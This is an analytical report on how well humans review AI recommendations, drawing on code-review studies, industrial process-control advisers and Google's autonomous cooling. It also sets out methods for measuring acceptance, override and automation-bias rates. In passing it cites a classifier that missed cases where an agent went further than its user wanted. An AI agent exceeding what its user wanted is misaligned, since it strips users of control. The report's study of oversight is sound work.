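In most companies, a colleague reviews a code change before it becomes part of the product. Programmers submit the change as a pull request, a set of edits that others can read, comment on, approve or send back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, their output had roughly doubled.

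The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The remaining human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests on which no human reviewer commented roughly quadrupled. Reviewers seem to have been able to review only a fixed amount of work carefully, and to have approved the extra work with little scrutiny.

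This did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, incidents in use, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The lost comments may have been mostly about style, or the harm may appear later.

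In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in public projects. Many of those projects review little code of any kind, so the figure is less striking than it first appears. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests in the sample, about 30 percent of the AI-written ones had at least one human reviewer, compared with 31 percent of the human-written ones.

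AI-written and human-written changes differed more in the kind of review they received. Among reviewed changes, humans did the review without any AI involvement for 8 percent of the AI-written ones and 25 percent of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, so counting comments overstates how much people evaluated the code.

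Whether a change gets human review may depend more on how many changes its contributor submits than on whether AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for AI-assisted changes than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it.

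### How many defects reviewers find

None of these studies measures the share of defects that human reviewers catch in AI-written code, but an older experiment gives some idea of what careful review can do. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 defects in small programs and had 29 developers review them. Reviewers working alone found a median of 50 percent of the defects, even though they were looking for problems and had no reason to hurry.

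Some of the reviews started from one written by ChatGPT, which identified 42 percent of the planted defects on average. Those reviewers also found a median of 50 percent. They kept 89 percent of the points ChatGPT raised, looked mainly at the lines it mentioned, and added little of their own. They saved no time. Similarly, an operator whose copilot flags some faults well could focus on those and become more likely to make omission errors elsewhere.

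AI reviewers have improved considerably since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that humans later confirmed. The best reviewer identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, up from 47.7 percent for a model five months older. It also found 64.2 percent of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change went in, so it can catch some bugs that got past whatever human review took place.

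The test counts only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't penalise false alarms. Performance also dropped sharply on private company code, partly because confirming a bug there more often required knowledge of the wider project. A model reviewing a setpoint change would face a similar difficulty if the reason to reject it came from last week's maintenance work and didn't appear in the process data.

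Programmers don't accept every AI suggestion, either. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 percent of those suggested by human reviewers. Many of the AI's suggestions may have been poor, and those that projects adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than human suggestions did. Without an independent judgement of each suggestion, we can't tell how often projects were right to reject the AI's suggestions and how often they rejected good ones.

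### What carries over to a plant

An operator who gets forty suggestions in a shift has fewer decisions to make, and far more time for each, than a developer who gets a prompt every few seconds. If fatigue comes from the pace, the operator should tire less. However, the operator also has alarms to answer, and Anthropic's testers were missing most of the dangerous commands well before their fiftieth prompt. The company that doubled its output is perhaps a closer parallel, because a plant that adds a copilot and keeps the same crew gives each operator more to judge with the same amount of attention.

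Mistakes in software are often easier to undo than mistakes in a plant. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a classifier check, because version control stores earlier copies of every file and the user can review the edits afterwards. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups in the same way, and 82 percent of those surveyed were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Some quick approval is therefore sensible in software work. In a plant, an operator can retype the old setpoint, but that doesn't restore a spoiled batch or retrieve under-disinfected water that people have already drunk.

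Code also usually passes further checks between approval and use. Automated tests run on a pull request, another reviewer may read it, and a company can release the change to a few customers first. These checks may partly explain the steady reversal rate that He and colleagues found. A setpoint takes effect as soon as the operator enters it, so approving one is more like approving a command than reviewing a pull request, and the evidence is worse for commands.

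Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its earlier article calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic's advice is consistent with the experiment if these reviews are rare and deliberate, unlike the stream of routine prompts the testers faced. But the experiment didn't measure how many errors people catch in such reviews, and most control-room recommendations fall somewhere between rare, deliberate reviews and routine prompts.

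Operators' greatest advantage is that they know their equipment. A tester in an unfamiliar codebase may have had little idea what a normal command looked like, while an operator with ten years on the same reactor knows at once that 194 °C is wrong. A temperature is also easier to read than a script, so operators will probably catch more than 13.6 percent of gross errors. These advantages help less with subtle errors, such as a recommendation of 184 °C based on a thermometer that has drifted.

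## What happens to advisory systems in working plants

Operators' knowledge of their equipment also gives them grounds for refusing advice. Process plants have used software to calculate better setpoints for decades. Operators have switched off or ignored some of these systems and routinely followed others. In other plants, engineers have connected the software to the controls, so it applies the setpoints automatically.

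### Controllers that operators switched off

The longest record comes from advanced process control (APC), software that adjusts the setpoints of the ordinary controllers beneath it. Most APC systems use a model of how each adjustment affects temperatures, flows and product quality to keep the plant close to its most profitable limits. APC isn't an advisory system, because it makes the adjustments itself, but operators can usually switch it off, which amounts to rejecting all its advice in advance.

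Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites average controller uptimes of 86 percent in a Shell survey and 77 percent in a study of ethylene plants. It also estimates that 25 percent of APC applications fail within months of startup and another 40 percent within about three years. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the uptimes cover only controllers that plants were still using. The article recommends monitoring software as a remedy, so the high failure estimates also support the case for buying it. Control Global reports that about 65 percent of APC projects are off by the third year if nobody maintains the models, but this may be the same estimate repeated.

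McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* claims that, in some cases, companies have activated or optimised less than 10 percent of the advanced process controls they installed. McKinsey sells help with this problem, and "some cases" could mean only a few.

Uptime can also make a controller look more useful than it is. In *Switching off*, Boder, an APC consultant, describes visiting an oil refinery where the optimiser for a catalytic cracker had been off for quite a while. Operators had gradually tightened the upper and lower limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. Boder calls this the most common problem with such controllers. A controller in this state can still be running, and in *Making APC Work*, Dhaliwal warns managers that an application can be online and deliver little benefit. Similarly,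 if operators let a copilot propose only half-degree changes, they could accept every one and the plant would run much as it did before.

Operators often have good reasons for switching a controller off. Boder's list includes models that no longer match the plant, important limits that the designers left out, and shifts that missed the training. At a North American pulp and paper mill that McKinsey describes, most operators distrusted the APC and ran the mill by hand. Their distrust was reasonable, because nobody had ever calibrated some critical sensors or properly set up several of the controllers. McKinsey reports that throughput rose 15 percent after a 12-week programme that fixed these faults and also pressed operators to use the APC.

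Operators also switch APC off for reasons that have little to do with whether the software is right. Boder has seen some do it because they would rather run the unit themselves, much as some drivers dislike cruise control. Operators also tend to turn off a whole large controller when one part of it works poorly.

A few sites lock most of the limits, so operators can do little except switch the controller on or off. Boder sees a drawback in this because good operators lose room to experiment. But operators who object have to turn the controller off, rather than quietly disabling it by narrowing its limits, and the engineers then have to find out why.

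### Two recent trials of AI advisers

Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist at Dow, told the trade magazine Chemical Processing that operators and engineers abandon AI advisers that can't explain their conclusions (*AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*). If nobody can explain what the software is doing, he said, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running.

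This is a sensible rule for someone who has to deal with the consequences, but it leads operators to judge advice by whether they can explain it rather than whether it is right. An operator who follows it will reject a sound recommendation that rests on an unfamiliar interaction between ten variables. The same operator may accept 184 °C from the copilot with the drifted thermometer, because that recommendation has a clear explanation.

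Dow has tested AVA, an AI adviser from the software company AspenTech, on a couple of its advanced process control (APC) applications. Dow's specialists asked it questions about a live controller and felt that the answers added little to what they could see in their existing tools. Dow hasn't given AVA to operators because it costs too much for the value it currently delivers, so no operator has had the chance to accept or reject its advice.

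Ashcraft expects less experienced staff, who are the least able to check the advice, to benefit most from such tools, but worries that they will carry out a recommendation without finding out why the unit was underperforming. The cause might be a restricted heat exchanger, a plugging instrument or a change in the feed, and an adjustment that suits one of these could create problems downstream if the real cause is another.

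*Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (Control Global, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a trial of the Honeywell assistant that Ford described. It covers a talk at Honeywell's user conference by Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, where operators use the assistant. The assistant serves the coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products. A sudden drop in steam pressure there can trip a compressor, shut down the plant and force it to burn off gas. One model predicts these drops 10 to 18 minutes earlier than operators previously could.

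The steam trial began in May 2025 and lasted a year. Klein said that operators had acted on "at least two" of the model's alerts, and took this as proof that it was usable in real time. Two is hard to interpret without the total number of alerts, because operators would have followed most of three but ignored almost all of 200. Two could still be plenty if each one saved a compressor, but there is no estimate of what would have happened without them.

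The trial also suggests that accuracy alone doesn't decide whether a plant keeps a model. One model predicted the level in the coke drums and another predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning, both with about 75 percent accuracy. The refinery dropped the drum model because the decision to switch drums also depends on other conditions. Klein saw strong potential in the heater model, partly because its output closely matched operators' experience. This match probably makes operators more willing to use the model, although they also gain the least from advice that matches what they already think.

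False alarms can lead operators to ignore a model that detects real problems. Oracle's *Training a machine learning model on time series telemetry to optimize manufacturing* describes a model that forecast dangerous pressure rises in a furnace 30 minutes ahead. It caught most of them in time, but it gave three false alerts for every correct one, and the operators began to ignore it. At that rate, responding to every alert makes sense only if preventing one event justifies four responses. Operators who don't have time for four responses may reasonably stop checking the alerts, but they then miss the real events too.

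### Plants where operators follow the advice

Few plants publish how often their operators accept setpoint advice. The Japanese steelmaker JFE has reported a 100 percent acceptance rate for a blast furnace.

The molten iron in a blast furnace has to stay within a fairly narrow temperature range. If it gets too cold, iron and slag can solidify inside the furnace, and if it gets too hot, the furnace wastes fuel. Operators control the temperature partly by changing the supply of powdered coal, but a change takes about eight hours to have its full effect, so they tend to overcorrect. *Automation on thermal control of blast furnace* (Masuda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that predicts the temperature up to ten hours ahead and recalculates the coal supply every 15 minutes. A pop-up window shows the operator each proposed change with a reason. In semi-automatic mode, the operator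 has to approve the change. In automatic mode, it goes ahead unless the operator rejects it within a set time, which is five seconds in the paper's example.

JFE ran its evaluation in semi-automatic mode in case the system malfunctioned. Operators pressed "accept" every time unless one of two stop conditions applied: an iron temperature more than 35 °C above or 30 °C below target, or more than two hours of reduced air flow because gas was not passing through the furnace properly. The typical temperature error was 1.6 °C smaller than under manual control.

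Masuda and colleagues don't give the number of recommendations, but the system waits at least 30 minutes between changes, so operators accepted at most 120 in each of the 60-hour periods shown. Such complete acceptance may have been a rule of the trial rather than the result of separate judgements. Either way, any wrong recommendation not covered by the stop conditions reached the furnace, so the protection came from the stop conditions, which would work just as well without an approve button.

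This was not necessarily reckless, because a blast furnace responds slowly. Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Control of Hot Metal Temperature*, calculate that the iron temperature doesn't begin to respond to extra coal for about four hours. An operator who notices a bad change within the hour can reverse it before it does much harm. The delay also means that the furnace doesn't require a veto window as short as five seconds.

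Other companies report results without acceptance rates. McKinsey's *An AI power play* describes a model at Vistra's Martin Lake power plant in Texas that gives operators new setpoint recommendations every 30 minutes to save fuel. After three months, the plant's efficiency had risen by more than 2 percent. Vistra then installed the system on another 67 generating units, with an average gain of 1 percent. McKinsey Quarterly reports that production at Freeport's copper mine in Bagdad, Arizona, rose 5 percent in the months after operators began using settings that an AI model recommended. If the advice produced these gains, operators must have followed a good deal of it, but it's unclear from the gains alone whether they followed half of it or nearly all.

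| Plant | Number of recommendations | Share accepted | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFE blast furnace | Not published; at most two an hour | All, outside the stop conditions | Masuda and colleagues, two of them JFE staff |
| Port Arthur coker, steam alerts | Not published | Not published; at least two acted on | Control Global, from a refinery engineer's talk at the supplier's conference |
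| Vistra power plants | One set every 30 minutes | Not published | McKinsey, which helped build the system |
| Freeport's Bagdad mill | Not published | Not published | McKinsey Quarterly, from a consultancy that sells AI projects |

None of these accounts shows how much thought operators gave to the advice. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about a case where an operator's thinking helped. A drive belt broke on a cooling fan in a plant with APC. The operator realised that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, so he or she adjusted its model to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator, on the same type of unit, could explain a feed cut only by saying that the APC had done it.

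The software in this anecdote acts by itself, but an advisory system would test operators in the same way. A copilot with no measurement of the fan belt would recommend cutting the feed. The first operator would have a reason to refuse, while the second would probably accept. Strobhar recalls an operator saying that APC "makes good operators better and bad operators worse."

### How Google moved from advice to direct control

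Google's data centres went from advice to direct control in about two years. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended ways to cool the buildings with less energy. Staff reviewed the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 a new version was making the changes itself in several data centres.

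According to Gasparik and colleagues, who worked at Google and DeepMind, the operators said the recommendations had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But the operators found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

The 2018 system worked in a five-minute cycle:

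1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence.
4. From the rest, it chose those that would use the least energy without breaking a list of safety constraints that the data centre's operators had written.
5. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen actions against a second set of constraints and then carried them out.

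Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the cooling would return smoothly to its ordinary automatic rules. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Google measured both figures against performance before AI control, so they don't isolate the gain from removing the manual step.

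Gasparik and colleagues base their safety case on the constraints, the second check and the ability to switch back. Operators contributed by writing limits in advance, when they had time to think, instead of judging a new proposal every few minutes. The researchers don't report how often operators had accepted the earlier recommendations, and they don't use acceptance as an argument.

A chemical plant can't copy all of this, because a cooling system can easily go back to its old rules, but when a reactor is halfway into an upset, there may be no ordinary rules that still apply.

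### Effort as the case for closing the loop

Other accounts of closed-loop systems also mention operator effort. Imubit's *Tuning out the noise in the industrial AI landscape* argues that no console operator can realistically adjust a dozen variables every five minutes, which would be 144 adjustments an hour. Imubit sells closed-loop control, but the arithmetic is correct. McKinsey's *AI in production* reports that operators at a plant with an AI-controlled mill and kiln could switch between on-screen advice and autopilot, and came to prefer autopilot. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Improving Delayed Coker Unit Margin* (2026) lists less manual work for the operator among the results of linking the optimiser directly to the controls of the coker at the SATORP refinery. JFE's reasons were a shrinking workforce and a furnace that was becoming harder to run.

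If operators don't have time to carry out all the advice, they don't have time to check it all either. An approve button saves them typing, but they still have to check each recommendation. A plant that adds the button because operators are overloaded should therefore expect them to accept more recommendations, but it has no reason to expect them to catch a larger share of the bad ones.

None of these companies cites a high acceptance rate as its reason for closing the loop. Imubit comes closest in *Closed loop AI in manufacturing*, where operators and engineers first compare the model's recommendations with their own judgement, and the plant closes the loop "once confidence is established". During this stage, the model runs alongside the existing controls without changing anything. This comparison is better evidence than a high acceptance rate, provided that people form their own view before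 they see the model's recommendation.

Some engineers consider advice without direct control a waste of money. In Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, the engineer Umesh Mathur says that optimisers in open loop "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits", while those in closed loop typically stay online 99 percent of the time or more. The 99 percent figure is surprising, because these optimisers work through APC, and the older surveys found APC itself running only 77 to 86 percent of the time. Mathur's figure may describe well-maintained sites. Vistra's results are evidence against his claim about open-loop optimisers, although the Martin Lake figure covers only three months and comes from a company that helped build the system.

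Suppliers disagree about whether industrial AI will move beyond an advisory role. Hatch's *Five signs your plant is ready for AI-assisted control* (2026) presents closed loop as the default for the company's product and open loop as an option for pilots and certain plants. In MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), sponsored by the software company AVEVA, AVEVA's product chief expects industrial AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, repetitive tasks.

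### Alarms and recommendations on the same console

Operators can miss critical information when a control system requires more attention than they have. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there in July 1994. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the alarms appeared faster than operators could respond. The system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informative, and operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion. After investigating, HSE recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

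The main references on alarm rates are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. Engineers usually cite them for a benchmark of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator in normal running, and a manageable maximum of about two. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, during which operators are likely to miss some alarms or silence them unread.

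At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator gets 72 in a 12-hour shift. A copilot that makes forty suggestions a shift brings the total to 112, or just over nine an hour, which is still below the upper benchmark of 12. If the operator already gets 12 alarms an hour, the same forty suggestions bring the total to more than 15 an hour. A copilot that proposed a change every five minutes, as often as Google's system recalculates, would reach the upper benchmark even if there were no alarms.

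The comparison is rough, because most recommendations can wait, unlike most alarms. But a recommendation may take more thought, because the operator must first decide whether to respond at all. HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response, so an operator who recognises an alarm should already know what to do. New advice could also arrive just when the operator is busiest, because a disturbance that sets off alarms also changes the copilot's inputs. Ford, writing for a company that sells such systems, concedes that another alert or recommendation that doesn't improve the operation only adds clutter.

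An adviser can also help operators with the alarms they already have. At Port Arthur, one part of the Honeywell assistant covers more than 300 of the coker's instrument tags. It shows operators what happened in similar past events and which response worked best. The refinery's own experts checked and approved this guidance before operators saw it, so the main check happened away from the console. Klein said it was most valuable to new operators, and the refinery is still evaluating it.

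HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a checklist for control rooms, asks whether some alarms prompt operators to do things that the plant should have automated. Engineers could ask the same about any recommendation that operators accept every time. It may well make sense to automate a small fuel adjustment within tested limits. But automating a cut in the chlorine dose at the water works would remove perhaps the only check that could catch a faulty analyser. The works would do better to limit how often the copilot can propose such a cut, so that the operator has time to test a sample each time.

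## Measuring acceptance and override rates in a plant

A plant's acceptance rate means little unless we know which responses the plant counted as acceptance. An operator may enter a recommended setpoint exactly, move only part of the way to it, make the change an hour later, reject the advice or let it expire. Sometimes the operator was about to make the same change anyway.

### Matching recommendations to setpoint changes

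Counting clicks is easy if the operator approves advice with a button. Under a strict advisory-only boundary, the operator types the value into the control system, so an engineer has to compare two records. One is the copilot's log of what it recommended and when. The other is the data historian, a database of the plant's past measurements and setpoints. The comparison could go like this:

1. Take a recommendation from the log and look up the setpoint at the moment it appeared.
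2. Search the historian for the operator's next change to that setpoint within a time window, such as 30 minutes.
3. If the new value is within a tolerance of the recommended one, such as 1 °C, count the recommendation as accepted.
4. If the operator entered some other value or pressed "reject", count it as overridden.
5. If the operator did nothing before the window closed, count it as expired.

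In this invented example, a copilot makes ten recommendations for one reactor's temperature, each more than an hour after the last.

| | Setpoint at the time | Recommended | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 °C | 184 °C | Entered 184 after 2 minutes |
| 2 | 184 °C | 182 °C | Entered 182 after 6 minutes |
| 3 | 182 °C | 185 °C | Entered 185 after 4 minutes, as the shift plan already required |
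| 4 | 185 °C | 183 °C | Entered 183 after 25 minutes |
| 5 | 183 °C | 179 °C | Entered 180 after 5 minutes |
| 6 | 180 °C | 184 °C | Entered 182 after 8 minutes |
| 7 | 182 °C | 180 °C | Entered 180 after 50 minutes |
| 8 | 180 °C | 183 °C | Pressed "reject" |
| 9 | 180 °C | 182 °C | Nothing |
| 10 | 180 °C | 178 °C | Entered 181 after 7 minutes |

The result depends heavily on the window and the tolerance.

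| Window | Tolerance | Accepted | Overridden | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Exact match | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1 °C | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 minutes | 2 °C | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The same operator on the same day can have an acceptance rate of 30, 50 or 70 percent, depending on how acceptance is counted. A sensible window is about as long as the advice stays valid, and a sensible tolerance is the largest difference that doesn't matter to the process. The tolerance should also be smaller than the recommended move. With a tolerance of 2 °C, leaving the setpoint at 180 °C would have been close enough to recommendation 9 to count as acceptance, so the third step has to require an actual change.

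Long windows can overcount acceptances when advice is frequent. Forty recommendations in a 12-hour shift come 18 minutes apart on average, so with a 60-minute window a single setpoint change could count as accepting three. Engineers can avoid this by matching each change to only one recommendation and closing the window when newer advice for the same setpoint arrives. They should also set the rules before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to choose rules that produce the rate they want.

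Recommendations 5 and 6 don't fit well into either category, because the operator followed them part of the way. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a measure called the weight of advice, which handles such cases:

weight of advice = (F − I)/(A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final decision. If we use the existing setpoint as I, the weight is 0.75 for recommendation 5 and 0.5 for recommendation 6. For recommendation 10 it is −0.5, because the operator moved the setpoint the other way. But the existing setpoint isn't necessarily what the operator would have chosen without the advice. An operator who already wanted 182 °C before recommendation 6 appeared wasn't influenced by it.

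### Changes the operator would have made anyway

Recommendation 3 counts as accepted under every rule in the table, though the operator would have entered 185 °C without it. The historian's data can't show this, but a comparison with cases where the recommendation is hidden from the operator can. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

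A plant could measure how much the copilot's advice changes what operators do by having it log some recommendations without showing them. If operators make the recommended change 60 percent of the time when the advice is hidden and 95 percent of the time when they see it, the advice accounts for only 35 points of the 95 percent acceptance rate. The plant should choose at random which recommendations to hide, but only from those it can safely do without, such as small fuel savings, and not from those that prevent accidents, such as cutting the feed before a reaction runs away.

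### Deciding which advice was right

An override rate, like an acceptance rate, does not measure whether operators judged the advice correctly. In the experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 percent of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so about two thirds of the overrides were mistakes. They still followed 61 percent of the wrong advice.

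To separate good overrides from bad ones, a plant has to judge each recommendation afterwards. The easiest evidence to collect is the outcome, such as whether yield rose or the furnace used less fuel. But outcomes also depend on other factors, including changes in the feed, so a good recommendation can be followed by poor results and a bad one by good results. This problem is worse in a slow process, because several other changes may have taken effect by the time the result is visible.

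Plant data also show outcomes only for the advice that the operator carried out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes the same difficulty in the courts, called the selective label problem. Researchers can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. They can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because judges may have jailed some of them for reasons the records don't contain. An operator may likewise reject a setpoint because of an odd noise from a pump, so the results of accepted advice with similar readings are not a sound basis for estimating what the rejected advice would have done.

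Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a partial solution by Kleinberg and colleagues. Courts had assigned cases at random to judges, some more lenient than others, so the researchers could learn something about the kinds of defendants strict judges jailed from those lenient judges released. A plant with rotating shifts could compare operators in a similar way. If one operator accepts nearly every recommendation and another rejects a tenth, the first operator's results give some idea of what would have happened if the second had followed the rejected advice. This works only if both operators get similar advice under similar conditions, and it doesn't justify letting anyone follow dangerous advice.

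Experts can review rejected advice directly. They should see what the operator could have known at the time, but not what the operator decided. They also need to know about goals that the copilot doesn't account for. For example, an operator has a good reason to reject advice to fire a furnace harder when a maintenance crew is working beside it, even if the advice is sound on fuel use.

A purely random sample would contain few rejections, so reviewers should sample accepted and rejected advice separately. Suppose operators accepted 9,700 of 10,000 recommendations. Reviewers examine 100 of the 300 rejected ones and find 10 wrong, which suggests that operators rejected about 30 wrong recommendations in all. They examine 300 of the accepted ones and find 3 wrong, which suggests that operators accepted about 97 wrong recommendations. The estimated a_w, the share of wrong recommendations that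 operators accepted, is 97/127, or 76 percent. However, 3 errors in a sample of 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 280 wrong recommendations among the 9,700 accepted. Even after 400 expert reviews, the true a_w could therefore be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent, before allowing for uncertainty about the rejections.

Engineers can also replay a recommendation in a process simulator, with and without the recommended change. This shows what would have happened if operators had followed advice they rejected, but only if the simulator models whatever made the advice wrong. If engineers start the replay from the drifted thermometer's readings, the copilot's mistaken recommendation will look correct.

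### Acceptance of wrong advice

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The most direct measure of failure is a_w, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept.

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, measured this among 210 nurses and physicians who judged photographs of chronic wounds. Each person saw six images with AI advice, which was wrong for three of them, and was not warned that the advice might be wrong. The average a_w was 0.29 among those with certified training in wound care and 0.46 among the rest. Three wrong recommendations per person are enough to compare groups of this size, but too few to tell much about any one person.

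This measure also includes errors that people would have made unaided. Someone who can't recognise the wound condition may agree with wrong advice because they honestly see the same thing. To isolate the advice's effect, a plant can ask operators to record their own choice before they see the copilot's, and then calculate:

switch rate = correct first choices changed to wrong ones / correct first choices followed by wrong advice

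If an operator is right at first in 20 cases where the advice is wrong, and switches to the wrong answer in 5 of them, the switch rate is 25 percent. Published rates can use a broader denominator. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology professionals estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, the professionals changed a correct answer to an incorrect one when the advice was wrong. Rosbach's team reported this as an automation bias rate of 7 percent. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the person's first answer was wrong, so the chance that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement must have been higher. However, people who judge the same image twice don't always agree with themselves, so the advice may not have caused all 38 changes.

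In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering game who were correct at first switched to a wrong answer in 1.7 percent of cases. When two AI systems agreed on the wrong answer, the rate rose above 10 percent. A plant that shows operators a second model's recommendation may see the same effect. If both models use the same thermometer, an error in its reading will often lead them to the same wrong recommendation.

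*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first choice already matches the advice. An operator who reads the drifted thermometer may choose 184 °C before the copilot recommends it. The switch rate doesn't count this mistake, which still reaches the reactor, so a plant needs a_w as well.

### Judgement and willingness to accept

Operators can lower their a_w simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general tendency to accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice with two quantities:

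d′ = z(a_r) − z(a_w)

c = −½[z(a_r) + z(a_w)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 97.5 percent becomes 1.96. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

Operator X, who accepts 98 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice, has a d′ of 3.3 and a c of −0.4. Operator Y, who accepts 97.2 percent of right advice and 86.4 percent of wrong advice, has a d′ of 0.8 and a c of −1.5. Their overall acceptance rates are identical, but Y's lower d′ means Y is worse at telling right advice from wrong, and Y's lower c means Y is more inclined to accept advice.

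People who judge advice poorly can also reject too much of it, instead of accepting nearly all of it. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people adopted its advice 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for X and Y, which also include advice the operator already agreed with.

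Measuring acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately is useful for judging a new display. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people using one interface followed 67.8 percent of the correct advice and 56.2 percent of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4 and 64.6 percent. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong, measured by d′, was hardly any better (0.38 compared with 0.31), and they mostly accepted more of both. A plant that measured only acceptance of correct advice might have called the second interface an improvement.

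d′ is unreliable when there are few wrong recommendations. If an operator accepts none of ten wrong recommendations, a_w is 0 and z(a_w) is infinite, so analysts have to apply a correction.

### Readings opened and time taken

A plant can measure how much operators check recommendations without knowing which recommendations were wrong. One measure is the share of necessary readings that the operator opened before accepting. If checking a setpoint change requires four trends and the operator opened three, the share is 75 percent. Another measure is the time to decision, from when the recommendation appears to when the operator accepts or rejects it.

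Short acceptance times are more informative than long ones. An operator who accepts a recommendation in four seconds, when opening the relevant trends takes twenty, probably didn't check them first. But the trends may already have been open on another screen, or the operator may have been considering the same change for an hour.

Opening many readings or taking a long time to decide is weak evidence that an operator evaluated a recommendation carefully. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. A long decision time may reflect careful thought or an interruption such as a phone call.

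People can also get better at finding errors without looking longer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, the students found 75.6 percent of the rare letters in the ordinary trials, compared with 68.0 percent without them. The students inspected about as many shapes and took about as long before deciding that no target was present, but they had become better at looking in the right places.

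A more useful measure compares the time an operator spends on right and wrong advice. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, only the participants who caught the error slowed down for it. But this measure again requires recommendations known to be wrong.

### Seeding wrong recommendations

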